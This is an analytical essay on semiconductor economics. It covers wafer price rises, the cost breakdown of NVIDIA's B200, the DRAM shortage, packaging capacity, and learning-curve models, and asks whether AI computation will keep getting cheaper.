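For later processes, transistors will get cheaper only if density rises faster than wafer prices. TSMC's plans to 2029 would increase logic density by 7% a year, so wafer prices rising 7% a year would cancel the gain. On imec's roadmap, logic in 2035 is 2.36 times as dense as at N2. If a leading-edge wafer cost the same in 2035 as in 2025, a logic transistor would cost 58% less. If wafer prices rose 5% a year, it would cost 31% less, and at 9% a year it would cost about the same. The price Apple paid for a wafer rose about 12% a year between 2013 and 2024. At that rate, a logic transistor would cost about 30%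 more in 2035 than in 2025, and the cost of SRAM would rise even more.

### Price rises for 2027

Manufacturers are also charging more for processes they already run. *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, June 2026) put the increase at 5% to 10% on processes that bring in 74% of TSMC's wafer business. A month later, Nikkei Asia reported what seems to be the same increase, due to start in early 2027. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* describes TSMC's prices as relatively steady until then, although some reports said the price of 4 nm wafers had already risen by about 10%.

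Customers who order more capacity for high-performance chips, including AI processors, than they originally projected would pay TSMC another 10% to 15%, according to Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026). Prices for the older 28, 16 and 12 nm processes could also rise by as much as 10%. By November, the research firm TrendForce was forecasting increases of 5% to 20% across all foundries for 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

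A wafer price increase on an existing process comes with no density gain to offset it. A 10% rise in the price of an N3 wafer makes each transistor on it 10% more expensive, which cancels the savings from more than a year of TSMC's planned density growth.

#### Cost or market power?

TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic" (Sohail, 2026, *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*). 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, attributes the planned 2027 price rise mainly to production costs, in particular materials, machines, and new factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Wccftech quotes TSMC's finance chief as admitting that American factories cost four to five times as much as Taiwanese ones.

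Higher costs are unlikely to explain all of the price rise. If production makes up half the price of a wafer, a 10% price rise covers a 20% rise in production cost, which is a lot for one year. The surcharge on unplanned orders is even harder to explain by cost and looks like a charge for scarce capacity, since an additional wafer costs about as much to process as the others.

TSMC's treatment of its customers also suggests that it could charge more. TechSpot relays a report that TSMC now considers a buyer's finances and data-centre progress when it allocates capacity, and demands cash for any part of an order above a credit limit. A supplier needs such rules only when customers want more than it can make at the current price, so TSMC evidently has market power that it is not fully using. Memory manufacturers, by comparison, have raised their prices fivefold since 2025. If the shortage lasts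 and TSMC changes its pricing policy, wafer prices could rise considerably further without any increase in production costs.

### Could competition bring prices down in the 2030s?

Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company, is the newest competitor. Its president said it would use TSMC's prices as a benchmark and charge "at the same level as, or a little lower than" TSMC for 2 nm wafers. Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*, puts that at around $20,000 per wafer. Because Rapidus plans to follow TSMC's prices, it is unlikely to lower them much.

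Rapidus cannot supply much yet either. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that the company had one factory and no customer committed to large volumes. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported difficulties in turning its transistors into working memory cells. Rapidus has since postponed full production of its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later, though it still plans to start making standard chips in late 2027, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

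Samsung and Intel have far more experience, but they may prefer higher prices to a larger market share. *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reports that AI demand has strengthened the bargaining positions of both Samsung and TSMC. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes discussion of whether TSMC's increases will let Intel charge more too. As long as all their factories are full, none of the three companies gains much by undercutting the others.

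Wafer prices could fall if demand for AI chips slows after the manufacturers have finished their new factories. A company that has already paid for a factory is better off selling wafers at any price above its running costs than leaving the factory idle. The investment makes up a third to a half of the price of a wafer, so a glut could push prices down a long way. Cutting the price of an N2 wafer from $30,000 to $20,000 would lower the cost of a transistor by a third, about as much as six years of density growth at TSMC's planned rate.

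Such a fall would happen only once, because prices can't stay below the full cost of production for long if manufacturers are to build the next generation of factories. It is also unlikely before about 2030, because a new process and its factories take five to seven years, and ASML expects to make fewer machines than its customers want through 2028.

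## Cost breakdowns: memory, packaging, power and profit margins

Cheaper transistors lower the cost of AI only in proportion to their share of what buyers pay. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic and gain the most from higher density, make up about 14% of the production cost of NVIDIA's B200 and less than 3% of its selling price.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one module (the processor with its memory and packaging). The table adds a selling price of $35,000, the midpoint of the reported $30,000 to $40,000 range.

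| Component | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% | 1% |
| NVIDIA's gross profit | $28,600 | | 82% |

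NVIDIA does not disclose what it pays, so Epoch AI worked from public reports. It assumed that a wafer costs $17,000, that 40% to 70% of the dies work, and that memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte. For packaging, it estimated NVIDIA's share of TSMC's packaging revenue and divided it by the number of modules shipped.

The loss from failed packages is the least certain item. NVIDIA can't recover the dies and memory inside them, so Epoch AI divides the cost of those parts by the packaging yield, which it put at 65% to 95%. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) has since reported a higher yield for CoWoS, the TSMC process that packages the B200. At a 98% yield, the loss would be about $80 and the module would cost about $5,500, with logic making up 16%.

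The 82% profit margin is probably an overestimate. NVIDIA sells most of these modules inside servers and racks, and it likely earns a lower margin on the other parts. It also has to pay for research and software out of this profit.

Other AI chips have a similar breakdown. Epoch AI estimated component costs for the AI chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon and weighted them by production. Logic's share was 14% in early 2024 and 13% in late 2025, while memory's rose from 52% to 63% and packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. Even if every cost were at an extreme of its range, logic's share in late 2025 would be between 9% and 19%.

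The gap between cost and price was just as wide for the H100. According to 3DTested, an analyst at Raymond James put its production cost at about $3,100, when the chip sold for $30,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that NVIDIA made a gross profit of almost $190,000 on each eight-H100 server, which it sold for about $270,000.

### Servers, networks, buildings and electricity

Bernstein Research estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion, of which 39% goes on GPUs (Techflie, 2025). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein attributes close to a third of the cost to mechanical and electrical systems, including 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC receive 2.5% to 3% of the total for the GPUs, which presumably includes packaging. If logic is 2.6% of a GPU's price, the logic dies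 alone account for about 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of investment into $430 billion for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for physical infrastructure. These are initial costs. Because buildings last longer than servers, Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre sets the annual cost, including the cost of capital, at 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks but only 13% for buildings. Its assumptions imply electricity costs of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the model's total annual cost of $8.5 billion. The table applies these rates to the Creative Strategies figures. It leaves out staff, maintenance and taxes, and the shares are rounded.

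| Part of the data centre | Share of initial cost | Share of annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 60% | 65% |
| Networking | 10% | 11% |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | 30% | 18% |
| Electricity | | 7% |

How long the equipment lasts affects annual cost far more than the price of logic does. In Epoch AI's model, the annual cost is about $13 billion if servers and networks last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

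Denser chips don't make generators or buildings cheaper, and some of these costs are rising. The Information reports that the gas turbine maker GE Vernova is raising its prices, and that data centres face delays in installing water cooling and connecting to the grid. These delays add to costs because chips lose value even while they sit idle without power.

### Two ways to use denser logic

If a chip designer uses higher density to make the same processor on a smaller die, the saving is simple to calculate:

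fall in total cost = logic's share of the total × fall in logic's cost.

By the estimates above, halving the cost of logic would lower the production cost of a B200 by 7%. It would lower the selling price by 1.3% if NVIDIA cut the price by only the amount it saved, and the cost of a data centre by about 0.5%.

NVIDIA uses higher density to fit more computation onto each die rather than to shrink the die, which it keeps close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. If the chip becomes twice as fast and nothing around it costs more, the cost per FLOP halves, however small logic's share of the total cost, because the memory, the building and NVIDIA's profit are spread over twice as much computation.

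Usually some of those other costs rise too. If v is the share of the total cost that has to grow in proportion to speed, and g is the gain in speed, then

new cost per FLOP / old cost per FLOP = v + (1 − v) / g.

When speed doubles, the cost per FLOP falls by 50% if v is 0, 25% if v is 0.5, and 5% if v is 0.9.

From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 2.3-fold and memory capacity rose 2.4-fold, so memory per unit of speed barely changed. The Raymond James analyst put the B200's production cost at about $6,000, almost twice the H100's, so production cost per unit of speed fell by only 15%. NVIDIA's gross profit per chip rose from about $22,900 at the H100's 2025 price to $28,600, but its profit per unit of speed fell by 45%. That fall accounts for nearly all the money buyers saved per unit of speed.

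#### Training

Training gains the most from faster logic because memory bandwidth seldom limits it. If an H100's arithmetic speed doubled, the chip would have to perform about 590 operations on each byte it fetches, twice as many as now, to stay fully busy. Much of the work in training would still meet that requirement. The network is more likely to limit training, because chips have to exchange results after every step, and chips that finish each step in half the time need links that are twice as fast.

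The same power and cooling equipment can also support more computation if each operation uses less energy. A building could support at least a third more computation with chips made on TSMC's A14 process than with N2 chips, because A14 needs less power. If energy per switch then falls as slowly as the IRDS engineers expected, most of the cost of power and cooling will rise with the number of operations per second.

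#### Inference

Generating text gains much less from denser logic. An H100 running Llama 3 8B on texts of 4,000 tokens runs out of memory before its arithmetic units are busy, so doubling the speed of those units would not produce more tokens. The cost per token falls only if the designer also adds memory bandwidth and capacity. Denser logic does help with reading prompts, and with short texts when there are enough simultaneous users.

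This imbalance is getting worse. Micron, a major memory manufacturer, says computing performance grows about threefold every two years while HBM bandwidth grows less than twofold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Adding enough memory to close the gap would make memory an even larger share of the cost.

### Why DRAM has almost stopped getting denser

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. To read the bit, a transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline, and a sensor at the end of the wire detects the charge. In *Memory Mania*, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) estimate that DRAM density rose about 100-fold per decade in the industry's best years but only about twofold over the past decade, or 7% a year.

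The capacitor is the main difficulty. It must hold enough charge for the sensor to detect, so manufacturers kept making it taller as they made it narrower, and its height is now almost 100 times its width. Even so, it stores only tens of thousands of electrons. The signal is so weak that small variations in manufacturing or temperature can cause errors, and it gets weaker each time the capacitor shrinks.

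DRAM technology is still improving. Samsung's newest process produces about 70% more bits per wafer than its process from two generations earlier. But Patel and colleagues conclude that prices now depend more on factory capacity and demand than on technology.

HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, for the same capacity, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni told Tom's Hardware. An HBM4 die has 256 banks that work in parallel, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die, and the data paths, power supply and vertical connections take up space. Sreeramaneni added that this penalty grows with every generation. In a package with two GPU dies, memory makes up around 90% of the silicon, so the roadmaps for denser logic apply to only about a tenth of it.

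### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026, demand for DRAM from AI data centres exceeded supply. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. Together these increases raised prices 3.4-fold to 3.8-fold in nine months. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) puts third-quarter DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion, more than the $115.8 billion that NVIDIA earned in its latest quarter.

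Silva reports in *New DRAM value‑per‑area chart draws attention amid rising memory prices* that a chip analyst who posts as Kurnal calculated in September that a recent generation of DRAM was selling for about $0.65 per square millimetre. An N2 wafer costs $0.28 to $0.42 per square millimetre, depending on which reported price is right. Silva relays the fair objection that the DRAM figure is a selling price for immediate delivery, while the N2 figure covers only the wafer and excludes packaging and defective dies. Many large buyers also pay less for DRAM, because long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of purchases.

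These prices reflect scarcity far more than production costs. TechInsights (2026) projects that DRAM manufacturers will make $1.6 trillion in operating income on $2 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2028, while their cost per bit keeps falling.

#### The effect on AI chips

Sources disagree about how much more HBM costs than ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware says HBM costs five times as much per bit, but TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes the prices as almost equal. The higher ratio seems to date from before the shortage. In August 2026, DDR5 cost PC buyers about $12 per gigabyte, close to the $15 that Epoch AI assumed for the B200's HBM. A year earlier, DDR5 cost $3.40 to $4.40 per gigabyte.

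At equal prices, a manufacturer earns about three times as much from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, which gives it good reason to charge more for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest type, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost $4,600 to $8,400 instead of $2,900, and logic's share of the production cost would fall to between 8% and 11%.

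TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will make up 47% of large cloud companies' investment in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares cover ordinary servers and storage as well as AI systems. *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the Winners* (Castellano, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects memory to exceed 30% of spending on NVIDIA's AI systems by the end of 2026 and 40% during 2027. If memory is 30% of a system's cost, halving the price of memory cuts that cost by 15%, far more than cheaper logic could.

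Such a fall is quite likely by the early 2030s. Patel and colleagues describe how earlier shortages led manufacturers to build too many factories, after which DRAM prices fell by more than 60% in the mid-1990s. Those booms peaked within one or two years, but Patel and colleagues expect this one to last longer. TrendForce still forecasts small price increases throughout 2027. When prices do fall, the drop will mostly reverse the increases of 2026, and any lasting decline will again depend on how fast DRAM gets denser.

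### Could three-dimensional DRAM restart the decline?

HBM stacks finished dies, so each layer costs about as much as another chip. With three-dimensional DRAM, manufacturers would instead build many layers of cells on a single die and process them together, as they already do for flash memory. They could then add capacity without shrinking the capacitor further.

The capacitors would probably have to lie on their sides, where they take up more area than when they stand upright. A new design therefore needs many layers just to match existing DRAM:

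new cost per bit / old cost per bit = (ratio of wafer costs × ratio of cell areas) / layers.

If each cell in three-dimensional DRAM took up ten times the area of a conventional cell and a finished wafer cost twice as much, 20 layers would only match the current cost per bit, and 40 would halve it. Three-dimensional DRAM would increase capacity more than bandwidth, because much of HBM's extra area goes to wiring and connections, which denser cells would not shrink.

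Three-dimensional DRAM could make a large difference by the late 2030s, but it is still in development, and forecasts for the early 2030s shouldn't rely on it. An earlier attempt at a denser cell, known as 4F², is a reason for caution. The 4F² cell is a third smaller than the standard one, so in principle 50% more cells fit into the same area, or about six years of progress at the recent rate. Micron worked on it for two decades and abandoned it in October 2026, concluding that it had no meaningful density advantage and was more complex and expensive to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM after two decades*.

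### Packaging limits supply more than it raises costs

TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging was still "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). New capacity needs factory space and specialised machines, and 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reports that builders are working around the clock and that machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

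Capacity is nonetheless growing fast, from just over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 70,000 in 2025, and is due to pass 130,000 by the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a target of 260,000 by 2028, which means growth would slow from about 100% a year to about 40%. If packages keep getting larger, fewer will fit on each wafer, so the number of finished chips will grow more slowly than wafer capacity.

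Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible price rise that would add about $220 to the cost of a B200, or 0.6% of its selling price. The improvement in yield to 98% would save about four times as much. The packaging shortage raises buyers' costs mainly indirectly, by limiting the number of chips on sale, which lets NVIDIA charge more for each. The shortage could ease as outside companies such as Amkor add capacity and Intel offers a rival process.

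### How much competition could lower prices

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Production and other direct costs took about 25% of its revenue, and research, sales and administration took another 8%. If competition eliminated the remaining profit, prices would fall by 67% and a dollar would buy three times as much computation. With a still healthy operating margin of 20%, prices would fall by 59% and a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much.

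A comparison with Google's and Amazon's own chips gives a similar estimate. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 1.9 times as much. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed raises these ratios to 3.9 and 2.9. Lower profit explains part of the difference, but the prices of the in-house chips also leave out design costs, and the TPU v6e has just 32 gigabytes of HBM, a sixth of the B200's. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, and their prices will show how much of the advantage outside buyers get.

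The saving for a whole data centre is smaller. If GPUs make up 39% of the cost and become 59% cheaper, the total falls by 23%. If server and networking prices also fell by 59%, the total would fall by about 41%.

NVIDIA's margin is starting to shrink, but buyers aren't benefiting. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives the company's forecast of a 71% to 72% margin for the next quarter. If prices stayed the same, that would correspond to a rise of about 13% in its costs. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have also led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

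Competition among chip designers may also shift profit to their suppliers. NVIDIA's rivals need HBM from the same few manufacturers, and each additional chip they plan to sell adds to demand while HBM is scarce. Buyers would get the full saving only if memory and packaging were plentiful too.

Even the full saving would come only once. A 2.4-fold gain equals about two years of growth at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured. After that, prices could fall only as fast as production costs, which fell just 15% per unit of speed from the H100 to the B200.

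## Learning-curve statistics and economies of scale

Once profit margins have shrunk, AI computation can keep getting cheaper only if production costs fall. Forecasters who expect such a fall often cite Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing:

C = a × x^(−b),

where C is the cost of one more unit, x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means that b is 0.32.

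### Why a steady yearly decline fits the data equally well

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, then x = x₀ × e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

C = C₀ × e^(−brt).

On a learning curve, cost falls by the same percentage every year if production experience grows at a steady rate. Researchers call this yearly fall the generalised Moore's law. Data from a period of steady growth can't show whether the added experience lowered the cost or whether something else did, such as research that would have happened anyway.

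The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. For example, if a product has a 20% learning rate and its annual output has long grown 41% a year, its cumulative output has doubled every two years and its cost has fallen 10.6% a year. The generalised Moore's law predicts that the cost will fall another 67% in ten years, regardless of production. Wright's law predicts a fall of 87% if annual output starts to double every year, but only 36% if annual output stops growing.

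Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, beer and transistors. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data up to that year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the generalised Moore's law was close behind. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The two laws did about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Production rarely fell much, so the data provide little evidence about how the laws perform in slumps.

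Cause and effect can also run the other way, because lower prices lead people to buy more. Economists estimate that a 1% fall in the price of memory chips raises sales by about 1.8%. If research alone made a product cheaper every year, and sales grew only through this response to price, a fitted Wright curve would show a learning rate of 32% even though nobody had learned anything from production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) but leave it aside. They also cite studies of technologies that improved a great deal while hardly anyone was producing them.

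### The error in a ten-year forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast based on the yearly trend is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. A forecaster measures the average change over the past m years and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast error then has the variance

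K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up. The second comes from measuring the drift imperfectly, and it grows with the square of the horizon.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for this and obtained the variance

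K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ].

Setting θ to 0.63 matched the observed errors best. For transistors, the reported drift is −0.50 and the reported K is 0.24, based on 38 yearly values, which give 37 yearly changes. These parameters give the following ten-year forecast.

| | Transistors per dollar after ten years | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 148 times as many | 39% |
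| 95% band, independent shocks | 26 to 840 times | 28% to 49% |
| 95% band, θ = 0.63 | 14 to 1,530 times | 23% to 52% |

This forecast would have failed if someone had made it in 2013. Based on wafer prices collected by Ben Bajarin, Apple's cost per transistor fell about 14% a year from 2013 to 2024, or only 4.5-fold per decade. Adjusting for inflation would add two or three percentage points a year, still too little to reach the band. The formula assumes constant drift, and for transistors the drift evidently changed. Farmer and Lafond had also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs showed no statistically significant decline, so the method's good record covers only technologies that got cheaper.

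Lafond and colleagues derived a similar formula for Wright's law:

σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² / (r_p² + s²)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, r_p is the average growth rate of experience in the past data, s² is the variance of that growth, and r_f is its average rate in the forecast period. This matters for AI because production is growing unusually fast. If experience grows three times as fast as it did when researchers measured the learning rate, and past growth was steady, the second term becomes nine times as large. For a ten-year forecast based on 37 yearly changes, it rises from 2.7 to 24, while the first term stays at 10. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the learning rate itself.

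### Learning in memory-chip factories

As chipmakers gain experience, they cut costs mainly by raising yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as many as 90% of dies can be defective early in a chip's life, and fewer than 10% later. Raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working die to one-ninth, about the same reduction as ten doublings of output at a 20% learning rate. Raising yield beyond 90% can save little more.

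Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips, using quarterly sales data on 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares with a model of how the firms compete. The learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%. The 28% rate usually quoted in the industry came from a simple comparison of average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one.

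Little production experience carried over from one generation of DRAM to the next. Making one generation noticeably lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Consistent with this, several firms entered the market successfully with no experience of the previous generation.

The 20% average is less certain than it looks, because experience is hard to separate from time even within one generation. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the estimated learning rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1%, although the average across generations barely changed. A later study of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found lower learning rates after accounting for each firm making several products. It also found that learning was faster early in a product's life.

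Higher production volume alone may not be enough to lower costs. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the falling costs to deliberate work on yields rather than to production as such. A factory that devotes all its machine time to urgent orders could therefore learn less per wafer than one that sets some aside for experiments. The paper also finds that when manufacturers transfer a process elsewhere, they lose some of what they learned while developing it.

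Most of the historical fall in the cost of a transistor must have come from fitting more transistors onto each chip, because learning that cuts cost by 20% per doubling of cumulative output is too slow to explain it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost fell 39% a year. Learning alone would have required cumulative output to grow 4.7-fold every year for 37 years. Even if the industry had started with a single transistor, it would by then have made enough transistors for more than 10,000 H100s for every person alive.

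### Which experience counts for AI chips

At a learning rate of 20%, the yearly saving depends on how quickly the relevant experience doubles.

| Experience doubles every | Fall in unit cost per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 89% |
| 2 years | 10.6% | 67% |
| 5 years | 4.4% | 36% |
| 10 years | 2.2% | 20% |

A forecaster can get almost any of these rates by choosing which output to count. Output of AI chips has recently doubled about once a year, judging by TSMC's capacity to package them. Output of leading-edge wafers of all kinds grows more slowly, because phone processors already used many of those wafers before the AI boom. The total of all silicon chips ever made grows slowest, since the industry is more than 60 years old. If that total grew 5% a year, it would double every 14 years, and cost would fall only 1.6% a year.

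The best evidence on this choice comes from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They used about 17,000 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 in which chip designers reported the prices they paid foundries for wafers. The data exclude memory chips. They estimated the learning rate three times, each time counting more kinds of experience.

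| Experience counted | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output of one technology | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

All three estimates describe the same wafer prices. A broader count gives a foundry more experience to start with, so its experience doubles less often and each doubling accounts for a larger fall in price. Combining the 22% rate with the rapid growth of AI chips alone would therefore overestimate the savings.

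In the broadest version, a wafer made on another of the foundry's technologies counts for 0.18 of a wafer made on the technology in question, and a wafer made on the same technology in another country counts for 0.14. For example, a foundry that has made ten million wafers on older processes and is the first to start a new one begins with the equivalent of 1.8 million wafers of experience. Its first million wafers on the new process raise that to 2.8 million, which lowers cost by only 15%. Without this carryover, its experience would have doubled many times over those first million wafers.

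Goldberg and colleagues infer from prices that foundries learn from production in other countries. Foundries that adopted a technology late, such as those in China, started at lower prices than the leaders had, and their prices then fell slowly, which suggests that they had already learned from the leaders. The researchers adjust for wages and for subsidies that stay constant over time, but they can't rule out that China subsidised the early years of production. They also note that some of the effect may come from better machines that every foundry can buy. TSMC usually adopts new processes first, so it has fewer leaders to learn from.

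Leading-edge wafers seem the most relevant measure of cumulative production for the logic dies in AI chips, with wafers from older processes given partial weight. Packaging is more specific to AI, so the number of AI packages is a better measure for it. But TSMC's packaging yield has reportedly reached 98%, so further learning can save little by reducing failed packages.

Recent chips don't show the fast learning expected if experience is measured by AI chip output alone. Cumulative output of AI chips certainly more than doubled between the launches of the H100 and the B200, so a 20% learning rate should have cut production cost per unit of speed by more than 20%. By one analyst's estimates, it fell by only 15%, and part of that came from higher density and shorter wires between dies rather than experience. These estimates are rough, and the B200 was at the start of its own learning curve,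 but they don't support a forecast of a 20% annual decline.

Production costs make up only about 18% of a B200's selling price, so a 20% fall in those costs would lower the price by less than 4% if NVIDIA passed on exactly what it saved.

### Economies of scale

Learning depends on how much a manufacturer has made in total, while economies of scale depend on how much it makes now. If orders fall by half, the engineers still know what they have learned, but each remaining chip has to carry twice the share of the fixed costs. With fixed costs F, annual output N and a cost v for each additional unit,

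cost per unit = F / N + v.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a law in which cost depends only on annual production. Its forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of the other laws at long horizons but less accurate at short ones, which suggests that scale and experience both lower costs.

A chip designer pays for design, software and mask sets once, however many chips it sells. If these cost $1 billion for a new chip, they add $1,000 per chip if the designer sells one million and $100 if it sells ten million. AI spending has already brought NVIDIA most of this saving. Research, sales and administration take only about 8% of its revenue. If its revenue doubled and these costs didn't grow, buyers could save at most 4%. Smaller designers have more to gain, since they spread similar design costs over fewer chips.

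Economies of scale in chip manufacturing are limited because each factory can make only so many wafers. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new factory at around $20 billion. Filling a half-empty factory lowers the cost of every wafer, but once it is full, meeting further demand requires another factory at about the same price. AI demand can therefore lead to many more factories without making each wafer much cheaper.

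Newer factories also cost more. Suppose a factory for the next process costs $30 billion instead of $20 billion. If it has a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month and pays for itself in five years, the extra $10 billion adds about $3,300 to the cost of each wafer. That is 17% to 19% of the reported price of an N3 wafer, about as much as one doubling of experience saves at a 20% learning rate. The denser process would have to fit more transistors on each wafer to offset the added cost.

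### Research effort behind each doubling

Research is the most important fixed cost for density, and the industry has needed more and more of it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the number of researchers needed to double chip density on the schedule of Moore's law had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is 6% to 7% a year over about 45 years. At the same pace, the industry would need almost twice as many researchers in 2035 as in 2025 to sustain the old rate of doubling, which it no longer achieves.

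Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating a constant doubling rate as the natural standard. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. The need for more researchers is therefore hardly surprising. This is a reasonable criticism of the word "harder", but anyone who needs computation to keep getting cheaper by a steady percentage still has to ask who will pay for the additional research.

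For now, AI companies will pay for more research on new chip processes. Chip buyers fund nearly all commercial research of this kind through the prices they pay, and AI spending has been growing much faster than 6% to 7% a year. This growth should at least let TSMC, its competitors and their suppliers hire more researchers and try more approaches at once.

### Will the AI boom make chips cheaper in the 2030s?

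The best argument that the AI boom will lower chip costs is that its benefits are delayed. Developing a new process and building its factories takes five to seven years, so the money manufacturers earned from AI in 2025 and 2026 will mostly affect chips sold after 2030. The boom has raised wafer and memory prices, but shortages end, and the additional research, factories and trained engineers will remain.

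The opposing argument is that experience stops doubling quickly once output stops growing quickly. Suppose annual output of AI chips doubles every year until the boom peaks. Cumulative output at the peak is then twice the peak year's output. The table shows what Wright's law implies for the following seven years, on the generous assumptions that the learning rate is 20% and that all experience with AI chips carries over to new generations.

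| Annual output after the peak | Cumulative output grows | Fall in unit cost over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 128-fold | 79% | 20% |
| Grows 20% a year | 8.8-fold | 50% | 9.5% |
| Stays at the peak level | 4.5-fold | 38% | 6.7% |
| Drops to half and stays there | 2.75-fold | 28% | 4.5% |

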